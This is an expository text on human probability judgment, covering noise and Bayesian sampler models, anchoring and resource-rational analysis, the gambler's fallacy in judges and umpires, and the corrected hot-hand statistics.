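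Costello and Watts argued that mental shortcuts could not produce this cancellation unless they already contained the rules of probability. The addition result is hard to explain if people judge each event by resemblance alone. But the result doesn't show that noise causes the bias, because anyone who started from coherent probabilities and moved each one the same fraction of the way towards 50% would get the same averages.

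Costello and Watts also estimated d for each student and found that students with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. However, they calculated d partly from the same estimates of combined events, which weakens this evidence. A student who overestimates combinations for any reason will have both a high d and many fallacies.

The correlation was meant to count against a rival theory by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues, in which people take a weighted average of the two parts' probabilities. An average always exceeds the smaller number, so the fallacy is the normal result and noise only hides it sometimes. Nilsson and colleagues had asked people every question twice and found more fallacies in the averaged answers than in the single ones. If noise caused the fallacies, one would expect the opposite. Costello and Watts replied that people round their answers,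 which creates ties, and averaging breaks the ties. Their simulation with rounding also showed more fallacies after averaging, 19% compared with 16%.

However, the original model can't account for the Linda results. It allows a fallacy rate of at most 50% and doesn't allow the combination to have the higher average estimate. Costello and Watts attributed the rates above 80% to problems with the wording, but people also favoured the feminist bank teller 56% of the time when betting. The model could allow higher rates if it assumed that people misread combined events more often than simple ones, but this would add another adjustable parameter. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticised the claim that noise explains the known biases, not the evidence from cancellation.

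### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues proposed that people read their samples correctly but adjust the result, because a small sample is unreliable. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut, which hit it and knocked it down, would be rash to conclude that every throw will. Bayes' rule combines the sample with a prior for how probable events in general are. In the simplest version, this amounts to adding b imaginary cases in which the event happens and b in which it doesn't. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, instead of 100%. For N instances and a true probability p, the average estimate is

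(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

This adjustment makes the estimates more accurate but less coherent. After the single throw, the person puts the chance of hitting the coconut at 67%, the chance of hitting it and knocking it down also at 67%, and the chance of hitting it without knocking it down at 33%. The last two should add up to 67%, but they add up to 100%. Each estimate is still more sensible than being certain after one throw.

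If people draw fewer instances for a combined event, perhaps because it is harder to imagine, the adjustment can make its average estimate higher than that of a single event it includes. Suppose b = 1 and someone judges a 5% event from 10 instances. The average estimate is (0.5 + 1) / 12, or 12.5%. If the person judges a 3% combination that includes this event from only 5 instances, the average is (0.15 + 1) / 7, or 16.4%. With separate random samples for each question, the combination gets the higher estimate about 65% of the time, which is more often than the original noise model allows.

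The accuracy of the estimates depends on the prior. Setting b to 1 means treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally common. Zhu and colleagues also estimated b from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". They got 0.27, which makes very high and very low probabilities more common than middling ones. A person who imagines 10 outcomes for a lottery ticket, all losses, would estimate the chance of winning at 8.3% with b = 1 and 2.6% with b = 0.27. Both estimates are far too high, so the prior helps on average but not for extremely rare events.

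When people draw the same number of instances for every question, the two models predict identical averages, with

d = b / (N + 2b).

The Bayesian sampler therefore passes the cancellation test equally well. The d of 0.25 in the weather experiment corresponds to two instances if b is 1. If b is 0.27, it corresponds to about half an instance, which is impossible. Either the prior is stronger than the British texts suggest or people draw different numbers of instances for different questions.

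The models make different predictions for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cloudy. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler fitted average judgments better. The best-fitting model for the spread of each person's answers depended on how many instances the researchers assumed people draw.

### Evidence from variability

How much people's answers to a repeated question vary helps to distinguish the models. In the original noise model, a person goes through every memory, so the variation comes only from misreading them and is the same for all probabilities. But *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers to questions such as the chance of rain on a random day in England vary most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. Adding bell-shaped noise to each answer can't reproduce this pattern, even if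 answers are limited to the range from 0% to 100%.

A small sample does produce it, because the number of rainy days among ten random ones varies most when half of all days are rainy. Later versions of the noise model therefore also assume that people draw a limited number of instances. The two models still differ in when the bias enters, as Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, explain. In the noise model, people misread instances while drawing them. In the Bayesian sampler, they adjust the total afterwards. With 10 instances, a b of 1 and the matching d of 1/12, the models predict the same averages but different standard deviations:

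| True probability | Average estimate in both models | Variation with noise | Variation in the Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.7 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 16.7% | 11.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 15.8 points | 13.2 points |

The Bayesian sampler always gives the same answer, 1 out of 12, for an event that never occurs in a person's samples. The noise model's answers for such an event vary because the number of misread instances changes from one attempt to the next. Sanborn and colleagues report that the variation in people's answers falls to zero before the answers reach the ends of the scale, which favours the Bayesian sampler.

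The same logic can be used to estimate how many instances a person draws, since answers vary less when they are based on larger samples. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a method for this and shows that it recovers the right number from simulated data. In the version with misreading, for example, a standard deviation of about 16 points in estimates of a 50% event implies 10 instances.

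Both models assume a pull towards 50%, but in five experiments, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) found that people's probability estimates for dice rolls were biased towards lower values. The estimates also varied most at some point below 50%. The Bayesian sampler can reproduce this pattern if its prior has more imaginary failures than successes, whereas the biasing mechanisms of the other models they considered can't. However, the bias didn't change with the number of options on display or with how high the probabilities generally were, so people evidently didn't learn this prior from the task.

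### Samples that resemble the previous one

Both models treat each instance as a fresh random draw, but one thought usually leads to a similar one. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods, has this property. Someone who glimpses an animal might first think it is a cheetah and then consider a leopard. If the leopard is more probable, it becomes the current hypothesis. If it is only a quarter as probable, it replaces the cheetah one time in four. Over a long run, each hypothesis is the current one for a share of the time equal to its probability. The method needs only the ratio between two probabilities, so the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is often very hard to calculate, cancels out.

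A short sampling run depends heavily on where it starts, which would explain why examples in a question influence the answer. Its samples are also autocorrelated, meaning each resembles the ones before it. In an experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe, people tried to press a key every three seconds, about a thousand times. Their errors were correlated even when far apart in the session. Most changes between presses were small, a few were huge, and large changes tended to follow one another. Independent bell-shaped noise has none of these features. A method that runs several chains at once and sometimes swaps them reproduces most of the pattern, although its largest jumps may be smaller than people's.

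The autocorrelated Bayesian sampler combines such a chain with the adjustment for small samples. Suppose someone glimpses some dots and imagines five possible totals, 22, 24, 27, 28 and 29. Three are above 25, so the person decides that there were more than 25 dots. Adding one imaginary case to each side gives a confidence of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. The number of samples also determines how long the decision takes. The same process accounts for the choice, the confidence and the response time, which gives researchers more ways to prove it wrong.

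Sanborn and colleagues conclude that noise is essential to thinking, because random steps let the mind explore possibilities it could never list in full. They cite an experiment in which people combined several visual cues and saw the same trials more than once. About two thirds of the departures from Bayes' rule that arose during the inference were random, and the rest were consistent. This shows that much of the error arises in the reasoning itself, but other kinds of faulty calculation could be random too. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied their model to the perceptual tasks that revealed this kind of noise, or extended it to choices between gambles.

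### Finer distinctions near certainty

Tong and colleagues trace the distortion of probabilities to how the brain represents them rather than how it samples events. People tend to treat a 10% chance as larger than it is and a 90% chance as smaller, but they hardly distort 0% and 100%. Theories that explain the bias only by a pull towards the middle, including both sampling models, can't easily account for this because the pull is strongest at the ends. For example, with a d of 0.25, an impossible event would get an average estimate of 25%.

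Tong and colleagues propose that the mind encodes probabilities most precisely near 0% and 100%. This would push estimates away from both ends, just as uneven precision makes a nearly vertical line look more tilted than it is.

They tested this on earlier data from 86 people who judged the percentage of dots of one colour, and on two sets of data about gambles. They let the data determine the shape of the precision curve, and precision peaked near 0% and 100% in all three sets. A model with equal precision everywhere fitted poorly near the ends. In a new experiment, 26 people saw percentages that clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. Their estimates shifted towards both clusters, while precision remained highest at the ends. People had apparently learned a new prior without changing how they represented probabilities.

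The variability in the dot data also conflicts with the simple sampling models, because it dipped near 50%, where those models predict a peak. Tong and colleagues explain the dip by a prior with a sharp peak at 50%, which makes answers there unusually consistent. Judging dots on a screen is different from recalling English weather, so answers in the two tasks may vary for different reasons. Their theory also covers only single probabilities and doesn't explain why people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts.

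### Resemblance and other gaps

Sampling models can produce conjunction fallacies, but they don't yet explain why Linda's personality makes so much difference. The Bayesian sampler can give "feminist bank teller" a higher average probability estimate than "bank teller" if people draw fewer instances of it. The explanation of the "ing" words instead depends on a detailed description making instances easier to bring to mind. These explanations make opposite assumptions about how detail affects sampling, so the theory needs a separate measure of what people sample for each statement. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people extend a small sample by judging how similar a new case is to the instances in it, which would make representativeness part of the sampling process.

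Other findings conflict with the simple models. Both models predict that a person's estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average, but Castillo and colleagues cite studies in which they add up to more. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 96 students about a student runner who was trying to run a mile in under four minutes. Of these students, 48% thought that running a fast second half and finishing in under four minutes was more likely than either event considered separately. Even if all three events were equally probable, the original noise model predicts that people would rank the combination highest only a third of the time.

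People's emotions also seem to affect the size of the bias. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, showed people a jar of 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones and asked them to estimate the chance of drawing various three-ball sequences, with each ball put back before the next draw. Two blue balls followed by a yellow one, for example, have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. People overestimated every sequence except three blues. In an experiment with 119 people, those who had first written about feeling angry, powerful or in control avoided extreme estimates and relied on representativeness more than those who had written about feeling anxious or weak. A sampling model can describe the avoidance of extreme estimates with a stronger prior or more noise, but it doesn't explain why feeling in control would change the prior or the noise.

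## Anchoring and the cost of thinking longer

A chain of samples that stops early gives an answer that depends on where the chain began. Some psychologists use this to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference between the wheel numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, about 36% as large. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

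People can also supply the anchor themselves. When Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many start from the sea-level figure and lower it to allow for the thin air. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from such a number and adjust it, but usually not far enough. This leaves open why people stop adjusting too soon.

### Stopping before the error is gone

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) argue in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* that people stop adjusting because going further isn't worth the time. Their account is an example of resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define in *Resource-rational analysis* as understanding cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Like Anderson's rational analysis, it starts from the problem the mind has to solve. The researcher then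 also specifies which basic mental operations are available and how much time or computation each one takes, and derives the best procedure a mind with those limits could use.

For numerical estimates, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Consider a small random change, up or down.
3. Accept or reject the change by the same rule as for the cheetah and the leopard: a more probable estimate always replaces the current one, and a less probable one sometimes does.
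4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, chosen to keep the combined cost of time and error as low as possible on average.

After enough steps, the anchor no longer matters. But each step removes roughly the same share of the remaining error, so each later step reduces the error by less and takes just as long.

Suppose that the wheel stops at 65 and that a person would estimate 33% from what they know. For simplicity, suppose also that each step halves the error on average, and that the person loses one point for each percentage point of error and three points for each step.

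| Steps | Average estimate | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 49 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 41 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 37 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 35 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 34 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The best plan is to stop after three steps and answer 37%, which is four points too high. If the wheel had stopped at 1, three steps would have led to 29%. If time counted twice as much, the best plan would be to stop after two steps, with an error of eight points. If error counted twice as much instead, the best plan would be to take four steps, with an error of two points.

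In general, if a is the anchor, x is the value that the person's knowledge supports and r is the share of the error that survives each step, the average estimate after n steps is

x + rⁿ(a − x).

For a given number of steps, the bias is therefore proportional to the distance between the anchor and x.

The model also explains why anchors have more influence on people who know little about the subject. Suppose a person's current estimate is 65% and she considers moving to 66%, further from the 33% she thinks most likely. If her belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, she accepts this step 72% of the time. If she knows less and the standard deviation is 40 points, she accepts it 98% of the time. Her estimate then moves away from 33% almost as readily as toward it, so extra steps help her much less.

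*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which early stopping produces two biases. In the model, people anchor on an outside number if they start from one, and tend to repeat their own last prediction if they start from that.

### Predicting buses for points

Lieder and colleagues tested whether penalties for time make people adjust their estimates less and penalties for error make them adjust more. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten earlier departure times, learned when a passenger had reached the stop, and predicted when he would leave. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither.

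The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and gave them no anchor. The second had 43, who first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The researchers measured adjustment by how much people's predictions rose for each extra minute of actual delay. On this measure, 100% would mean the anchor had no influence.

| Costs in the round | Adjustment without a supplied anchor | Adjustment with a supplied anchor |
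|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions held in both experiments. This is evidence against an earlier view that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves and that supplied anchors work differently.

However, the percentages make the anchoring look stronger than it was, because the computer drew the actual departure times at random and participants couldn't have known them. Suppose a passenger reaches the stop at the same time on two mornings, and the bus is 2 minutes late on one and 14 on the other. A perfect forecaster can't tell the mornings apart, so it gives the same answer for both, perhaps 6 minutes. That answer is too high for one morning and too low for the other, which on this measure looks like a failure to adjust from an anchor of 6 minutes.

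The second experiment provides more direct evidence of anchoring, because the stated time shifted people's predictions. People predicted 10.0 minutes on average when given the earlier time and 12.1 when given the later one. The anchors were 3 minutes after the scheduled departures of the first and second buses, which are 20 minutes apart in the paper's example timetable. Given that gap, the predictions kept only about 10% of the difference between the anchors, compared with 36% for the wheel. The starting points the researchers calculated from these predictions were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, although the anchors in the example would be at 3 and 23. The experiments show clearly that people trade accuracy for speed when the incentives change, but not that they do so by adjusting from the anchor.

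Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two levels of each cost. People may choose the number of adjustments finely, as the model assumes, or switch between a quick and a careful way of estimating.

### Rivers against the clock

If people need time to adjust away from an anchor, a time limit should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. They were testing an older model, in which people adjust steadily in one direction until they reach a plausible value. The same prediction about time follows from Lieder and colleagues' model.

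In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading that the true length was above or below a number that was either about half the true length or twice it. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer with the high numbers, a very large anchoring effect. Half of the participants had about two minutes for 30 rivers, and the rest had as long as they liked. The anchoring effect was not reliably larger with the time limit.

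This study is a weak test, because the time limit hardly changed how long people spent on each river. Most people with the limit completed only 12 to 17 rivers in a median time of 124 seconds, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. Nearly everyone without it completed the full list, in a median time of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. The two groups also reported feeling about equally hurried.

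The other three studies limited the time for each question. In two of them, which used new ways of answering, the anchoring effect largely disappeared. The fourth study used standard questions and found the usual anchoring, but again no effect of time, which makes it the strongest evidence against the adjustment models. A defender of these models could reply that none of the studies paid participants for accuracy, so they may have made few adjustments even when they had plenty of time.

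Other explanations of anchoring don't involve time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people are reluctant to make adjustments that seem extreme. Its experiments varied how extreme an adjustment seemed by using the last digit of each participant's phone number, which participants could see was random. Someone who stops adjusting for this reason would stop at the same point however long they had to think.

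### How many samples a decision deserves

The same trade-off applies even when a person's samples aren't biased towards a starting point. People often seem to base a decision on one or a few samples, which is too few to estimate a probability well. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found in *One and Done?* that when each sample takes time, making many quick decisions from very few samples can earn more in the long run than making fewer, better ones, under reasonable assumptions about that time.

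For example, suppose that a forager repeatedly chooses between two trees, only one of which has fruit, and that what she knows makes the left tree 70% likely each time. She imagines one or more outcomes and picks the tree that has fruit in most of them. With one sample, she picks the left tree 70% of the time and finds fruit with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. With unlimited samples she would always pick the left tree and find fruit 70% of the time. If each sample takes one second, her results depend on how long it takes to walk to a tree and search it:

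| Samples per choice | Chance of finding fruit | Finds per hour if searching takes 10 seconds | Finds per hour if searching takes 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 40.9 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 | 41.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 138 | 41.0 |

One sample is clearly best when searching is quick. When searching is slow, three samples are best, but only by a very small margin.

A person who uses one sample chooses each option about as often as that option is likely to be right. Psychologists call this probability matching and have often treated it as a mistake, since always choosing the more likely option would be right more often. The calculation gives a reason for probability matching, and for the everyday predictions that look like single draws from the posterior. But it assumes that another choice always follows and that no single mistake is serious. Neither is true for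 a patient deciding once whether to have an operation, so taking a few more samples is worth the time.

### The cost of a precise belief

Thinking might also be costly because precise beliefs are hard to maintain, however quickly a person forms them. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, worked out what this would mean for someone who watches flips of a coin and estimates its probability of heads. In their theory, the person holds whichever distribution of belief minimises

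distance from the Bayesian posterior + λ × cost of the distribution,

where λ determines how much the cost matters. They compared two possible costs, which turn out to have opposite effects.

One is a precision cost, which is higher for beliefs concentrated on a narrow range of values. The best compromise is to flatten the posterior a little after every flip, which weakens the influence of all earlier flips each time. With a λ of 0.1, each flip has 1/1.1, or 91%, of the weight of the one after it, so a flip from ten flips ago has only 39% of the weight of the latest. The person never becomes certain, and her estimate keeps following recent flips. If p is the true probability of heads, her long-run average estimate is

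(p + λ) / (1 + 2λ).

For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, this comes to about 17%.

The other is an unpredictability cost, which is higher for beliefs that make the next flip hard to predict. It pushes estimates towards 0% or 100%. With the same λ, the person eventually puts the chance of heads at about 8%.

People could therefore either overestimate or underestimate rare events because thinking takes time and effort. Both errors occur. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues note that in some experiments on risky choices, people treat probabilities as less extreme than they are, and so overestimate rare events, but that people underestimate rare events they have learned about from experience.

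Their later study, *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024), tested the two costs. Participants watched lightning strike one of two rods 200 times, then repeatedly predicted which rod it would strike next while the probabilities stayed the same. Models with the unpredictability cost fitted 60% of the participants best, and models with the precision cost fitted the other 40% best. Only models with the precision cost could reproduce people's tendency to lean towards the most recent strike but away from some earlier ones.

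### Learning to infer

People might also save effort by learning how to answer the kinds of question they usually meet instead of working out each answer from scratch. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that the brain learns a mapping from problems to answers, and tunes it so that the answers are as close as possible to the Bayesian ones on average. Because the mapping has limited capacity, it becomes accurate for common problems by giving up accuracy on rare ones.

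A doctor might work at a clinic where half of the patients tested for a disease have it. The test detects 80% of cases and has a 10% false-positive rate, so about 89% of the patients who test positive are ill. The doctor can learn to say "about 89%" after a positive result without thinking about the base rate, because it never changes. If she then uses the same test in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, that answer is about 12 times too high. A doctor whose patients differed widely in risk, but whose tests were all weak, would learn to rely on the base rate and would react too little to an unusually good test.

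Dasgupta and colleagues use this idea to explain why people neglect the prior in some studies and the evidence in others. In a new experiment, they changed the mix of problems that people saw, and this shifted whether people underweighted the prior or the evidence. The experiment supports the idea more strongly than an explanation of old results does, because the experimenters controlled people's experience instead of guessing at it.

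Some results described earlier also fit the theory, although they didn't come from tests of it. Feedback improved people's answers to the bookbag problems and the questions about business projects, but many people made errors when the problem changed.

A matched prior explains why people know roughly how much films earn. Learned inference adds that the way people use this knowledge may be adapted to familiar problems, because a limited mind can't prepare equally well for all problems. Someone could therefore have the right prior and still answer badly when a question takes an unfamiliar form. But outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which problems a person has met or which ones the mind treats as similar, so they can adjust their assumptions about both to fit the errors they find.

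### Choosing the cost after seeing the error

A similar objection applies to all resource-rational explanations. If researchers can choose the cost of thinking after they see an error, they can make almost any error look like a sensible way to save effort.

In anchoring experiments that Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich published in 2006, people adjusted their estimates by 101% of the distance to the correct answer under normal conditions, but by only 72% when they had to remember eight letters at the same time. Lieder and his co-authors fitted their model to this result by estimating the cost of one adjustment, which nobody had measured separately, from the answers. The estimated cost was about 1,500 times as high with the letters (4.58% of the cost of error) as without them (0.003%).

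Memory load and warnings may not affect anchoring. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of this line of research, with 657 people in all. Anchoring was robust, but neither a memory load nor a warning about the bias changed it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replications, lists another failed attempt to reproduce the warning effect. The model had accounted for both effects, so its fit to published results is weak evidence that it is correct.

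Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) published the model and compared it with existing results on anchoring years before the bus experiments, so some of its predictions came before the data. The model implies that people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher, whatever the exact penalties are, and the bus experiments confirmed this. But the experiments were not preregistered, as Röseler and colleagues point out, and any theory in which effort improves an estimate makes the same two predictions. The model has been less successful at predicting the size of effects. In a simulation of one earlier experiment, an incentive to be accurate reduced anchoring by 42%, compared with 8% in the experiment itself.

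Some errors are also hard to explain by the time and effort that thinking takes. A person who stops thinking early might change her mind too little after seeing evidence against her belief, but stopping early doesn't explain why people sometimes become more convinced. Members of a doomsday cult did so in the 1950s, when the date they had predicted passed without incident.

Researchers have less freedom to choose a cost if they estimate it from one set of problems and check it against another. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues did this in the lightning task by estimating each person's costs twice, once from rounds in which both rods had a reasonable chance of being struck and once from rounds in which one rod was much likelier. Across people, the two estimates correlated at 0.75 for the precision cost and 0.47 for the unpredictability cost, so they reflect something fairly stable about each person,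 at least within one task. For the precision cost, that could still be a fixed rate of forgetting unrelated to saving effort.

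## Streaks, coin flips and the hot hand

In the lightning task, recent strikes influenced people's predictions even though the probabilities stayed the same. Two well-known beliefs about streaks also lead people to predict from recent outcomes. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak in a random sequence makes the opposite outcome more likely, as when a roulette player thinks black is due after three reds. The hot-hand belief is that someone who has just succeeded several times in a row is more likely than usual to succeed again.

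Someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a 50% chance after any streak, but someone who doesn't know how the coin is weighted should expect a streak to continue. If she starts out treating every possible weighting as equally likely, three heads in a row should raise her probability of a fourth to 80%. Doubts about the coin can't justify the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails after a run of heads, because they should raise her estimate of heads.

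Tversky and Kahneman traced the gambler's fallacy to a "belief in the law of small numbers", the expectation that even a short sequence will resemble the long run. In Rabin's model, people treat coin flips like draws from an urn without replacement. If the imaginary urn starts with five heads and five tails, then after three heads are drawn, only two of the remaining seven are heads, so the chance of another head seems to be 29%.

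The same mistake can produce a belief in the hot hand. Someone with this urn in mind thinks that a basketball player who makes half of his shots has only an 8% chance of making three shots in a row, when the true figure is 12.5%. Streaks surprise her too much, so she is too quick to conclude that the player is hot.

### Roulette players in Reno

Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, used 18 hours of security video from a roulette table in Reno, Nevada, to follow 139 players over 904 spins. They tested whether each player favoured or avoided numbers that had come up unusually often since the player sat down. Of the 93 players they could classify in their simplest analysis, 48 tended to avoid those numbers, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, and 45 tended to favour them. Favouring them would make sense if the wheel might be uneven, but there was no sign of this in the spins.

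Averaging over all the players would largely hide these opposite habits. In *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, Croson and Sundali (2005) analyzed the group as a whole and found reliable but small biases. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, likewise report that the gambler's fallacy occurs reliably in a subset of observers.

Sundali and Croson also checked whether players bet on more numbers after winning, as they might if they felt lucky. They could classify 89 players on both habits:

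| | Avoided numbers that had come up often | Favoured them |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on more numbers after a win | 42 | 10 |
| Bet on fewer numbers after a win | 5 | 32 |

So nearly half of the players behaved as if the wheel's streaks would end and their own would continue. But the video doesn't show what the players believed, and those who had just won may have bet more because they had more chips. The gambler's fallacy did not make their bets any worse, because almost every bet on this kind of wheel loses an average of 5.26%, whichever number the player chooses.

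### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The gambler's fallacy can do more harm when people judge real cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. They asked whether a "yes" (granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike) made another "yes" less likely.

| Decisions | Change in the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" |
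|---|---|
| Asylum, all 150,357 decisions | −0.5 percentage points |
| Asylum, similar cases on the same day, without the most extreme judges | −3.3 points |
| Loans, officers paid for every approval | −8 points |
| The same, only officers with moderate approval rates | −23 points |
| Loans, officers with moderate approval rates paid for accuracy | −5 points |
| Pitches, consecutive calls | −1.5 points |

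The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and the judges normally heard them in order of arrival, so the merits of one case should not have made the next one weaker. In baseball, cameras recorded where each pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place. They found that umpires judged these pitches differently depending on the previous call.

The order of earlier decisions mattered as well as their number. Asylum judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials. After a grant followed by a denial, their grant rate did not differ reliably from the rate after two denials. Judges trying to keep to a quota should have treated the two mixed sequences alike, since each contains one grant.

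The effect in baseball was 10 to 15 times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. Umpires would show this pattern if they started with a mistaken prior and used Bayes' rule to combine it with what they see. Suppose an umpire gives the next pitch a 31% chance of being a strike after calling a ball, but 28% after calling a strike. For a pitch near the edge, what he sees might be 2.4 times as probable for a strike as for a ball. The posterior is then 52% after a called ball and 48% after a called strike, so his call changes. For an obvious strike, what he sees might be 1,000 times as probable, and the posterior is above 99% either way.

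The loan experiment had a flaw. Officers read that the files came at random from a large pool, but most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. The next loan was therefore good 60% of the time after a good loan and 80% of the time after a bad one, so it was correct to expect a reversal. Chen and colleagues argue that the officers hadn't noticed this. If they had, those with the strongest reasons to be accurate would have reversed most often, but they reversed least. Still, the flaw makes it harder to call every reversal an error.

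Chen and colleagues also couldn't rule out contrast effects, in which a case looks weaker because it follows a strong one. A record of decisions can't show whether a judge expected a weak case before opening the file or found it weak after reading it.

### The share of heads after a head

Researchers can also make mistakes about streaks. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested for the hot hand in 26 basketball players at Cornell University. Most players took 100 shots, from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average, they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically reliable, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

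Their test assumed that a player whose chances never change will do equally well, on average, after hits and after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved that this assumption is wrong for a limited number of shots. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down each result that comes immediately after a head.

| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
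|---|---|---|
| TTT | None | Undefined |
| TTH | None | Undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences with a defined share are equally likely, so the average share is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42%. The coin is still fair. The table contains eight written results, and four of them are heads. The average is below one half because it gives each sequence the same weight, so the two heads from HHH count no more than the single tail from HTT.

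Bayes' rule gives another way to see this. Suppose someone picks one written result at random from a sequence, and it is the second flip. If that flip was a tail, it was certain to be picked because it was the only result written down. If it was a head, the third flip was written down too, so the second had only a 50% chance of being picked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 for a tail, and the probability of a head is 1/3. If the pick is the third flip, the probability of a head is still 1/2. The second and third flips are each picked half the time, so the overall probability of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

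The bias shrinks as the sequence gets longer, but grows with the length of the streak. Over 100 shots, a player with a constant 50% chance of making each shot should appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, whereas the Cornell players shot slightly better after three hits.

Most people, including researchers, find this hard to believe, and Miller and Sanjurjo describe a bet that exploits their disbelief. A ticket costs $5, and someone flips a fair coin four times. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no flip follows a head, they flip the coin another four times. The ticket is worth only $4 on average, though $5 seems like a fair price.

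Comparing each judge's decisions with that judge's own average creates a related bias, making consecutive decisions look negatively correlated even when they aren't. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for differences between judges in other ways in their main analysis.

### What the corrected basketball data show

Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias expected from each player's number of shots and overall success rate. This raised the average advantage after three hits from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points more accurate than the median one. Of the 25 players with enough data, 19 shot better after hits. A test that avoids the bias by comparing each player's record with random reorderings of the same shots also found reliable evidence of a hot hand.

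Other shooting data gave similar results. In a replication with only 40 shots per player, the correction turned a disadvantage of 2 percentage points into an advantage of about 18. The corrected advantage was 8 points in 28 years of NBA three-point contests, and 7 and 4 points in two experiments with many more shots per player.

It is less certain how many players have a hot hand. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) argues that measuring the hot hand well would take much more data, and finds evidence for only one shooter in the one experiment it reanalysed. In the Cornell data, one man had a corrected advantage of 56 points. Without him, the average would still be about 11 points, so he doesn't account for the whole effect. However, 100 shots are too few to say much about most individuals.

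The advantage after a streak also understates how much better a hot player shoots, because three hits are only weak evidence that someone is hot. Suppose a player is hot a fifth of the time, in long spells, and makes 70% of his shots when hot and 45% otherwise. After three hits, Bayes' rule gives a 48% probability that he is hot, so he should make about 57% of his next shots. After three misses, the probability is 4% and he should make about 46%. The statistics would therefore show a gap of only 11 points, although he shoots 25 points better when hot.

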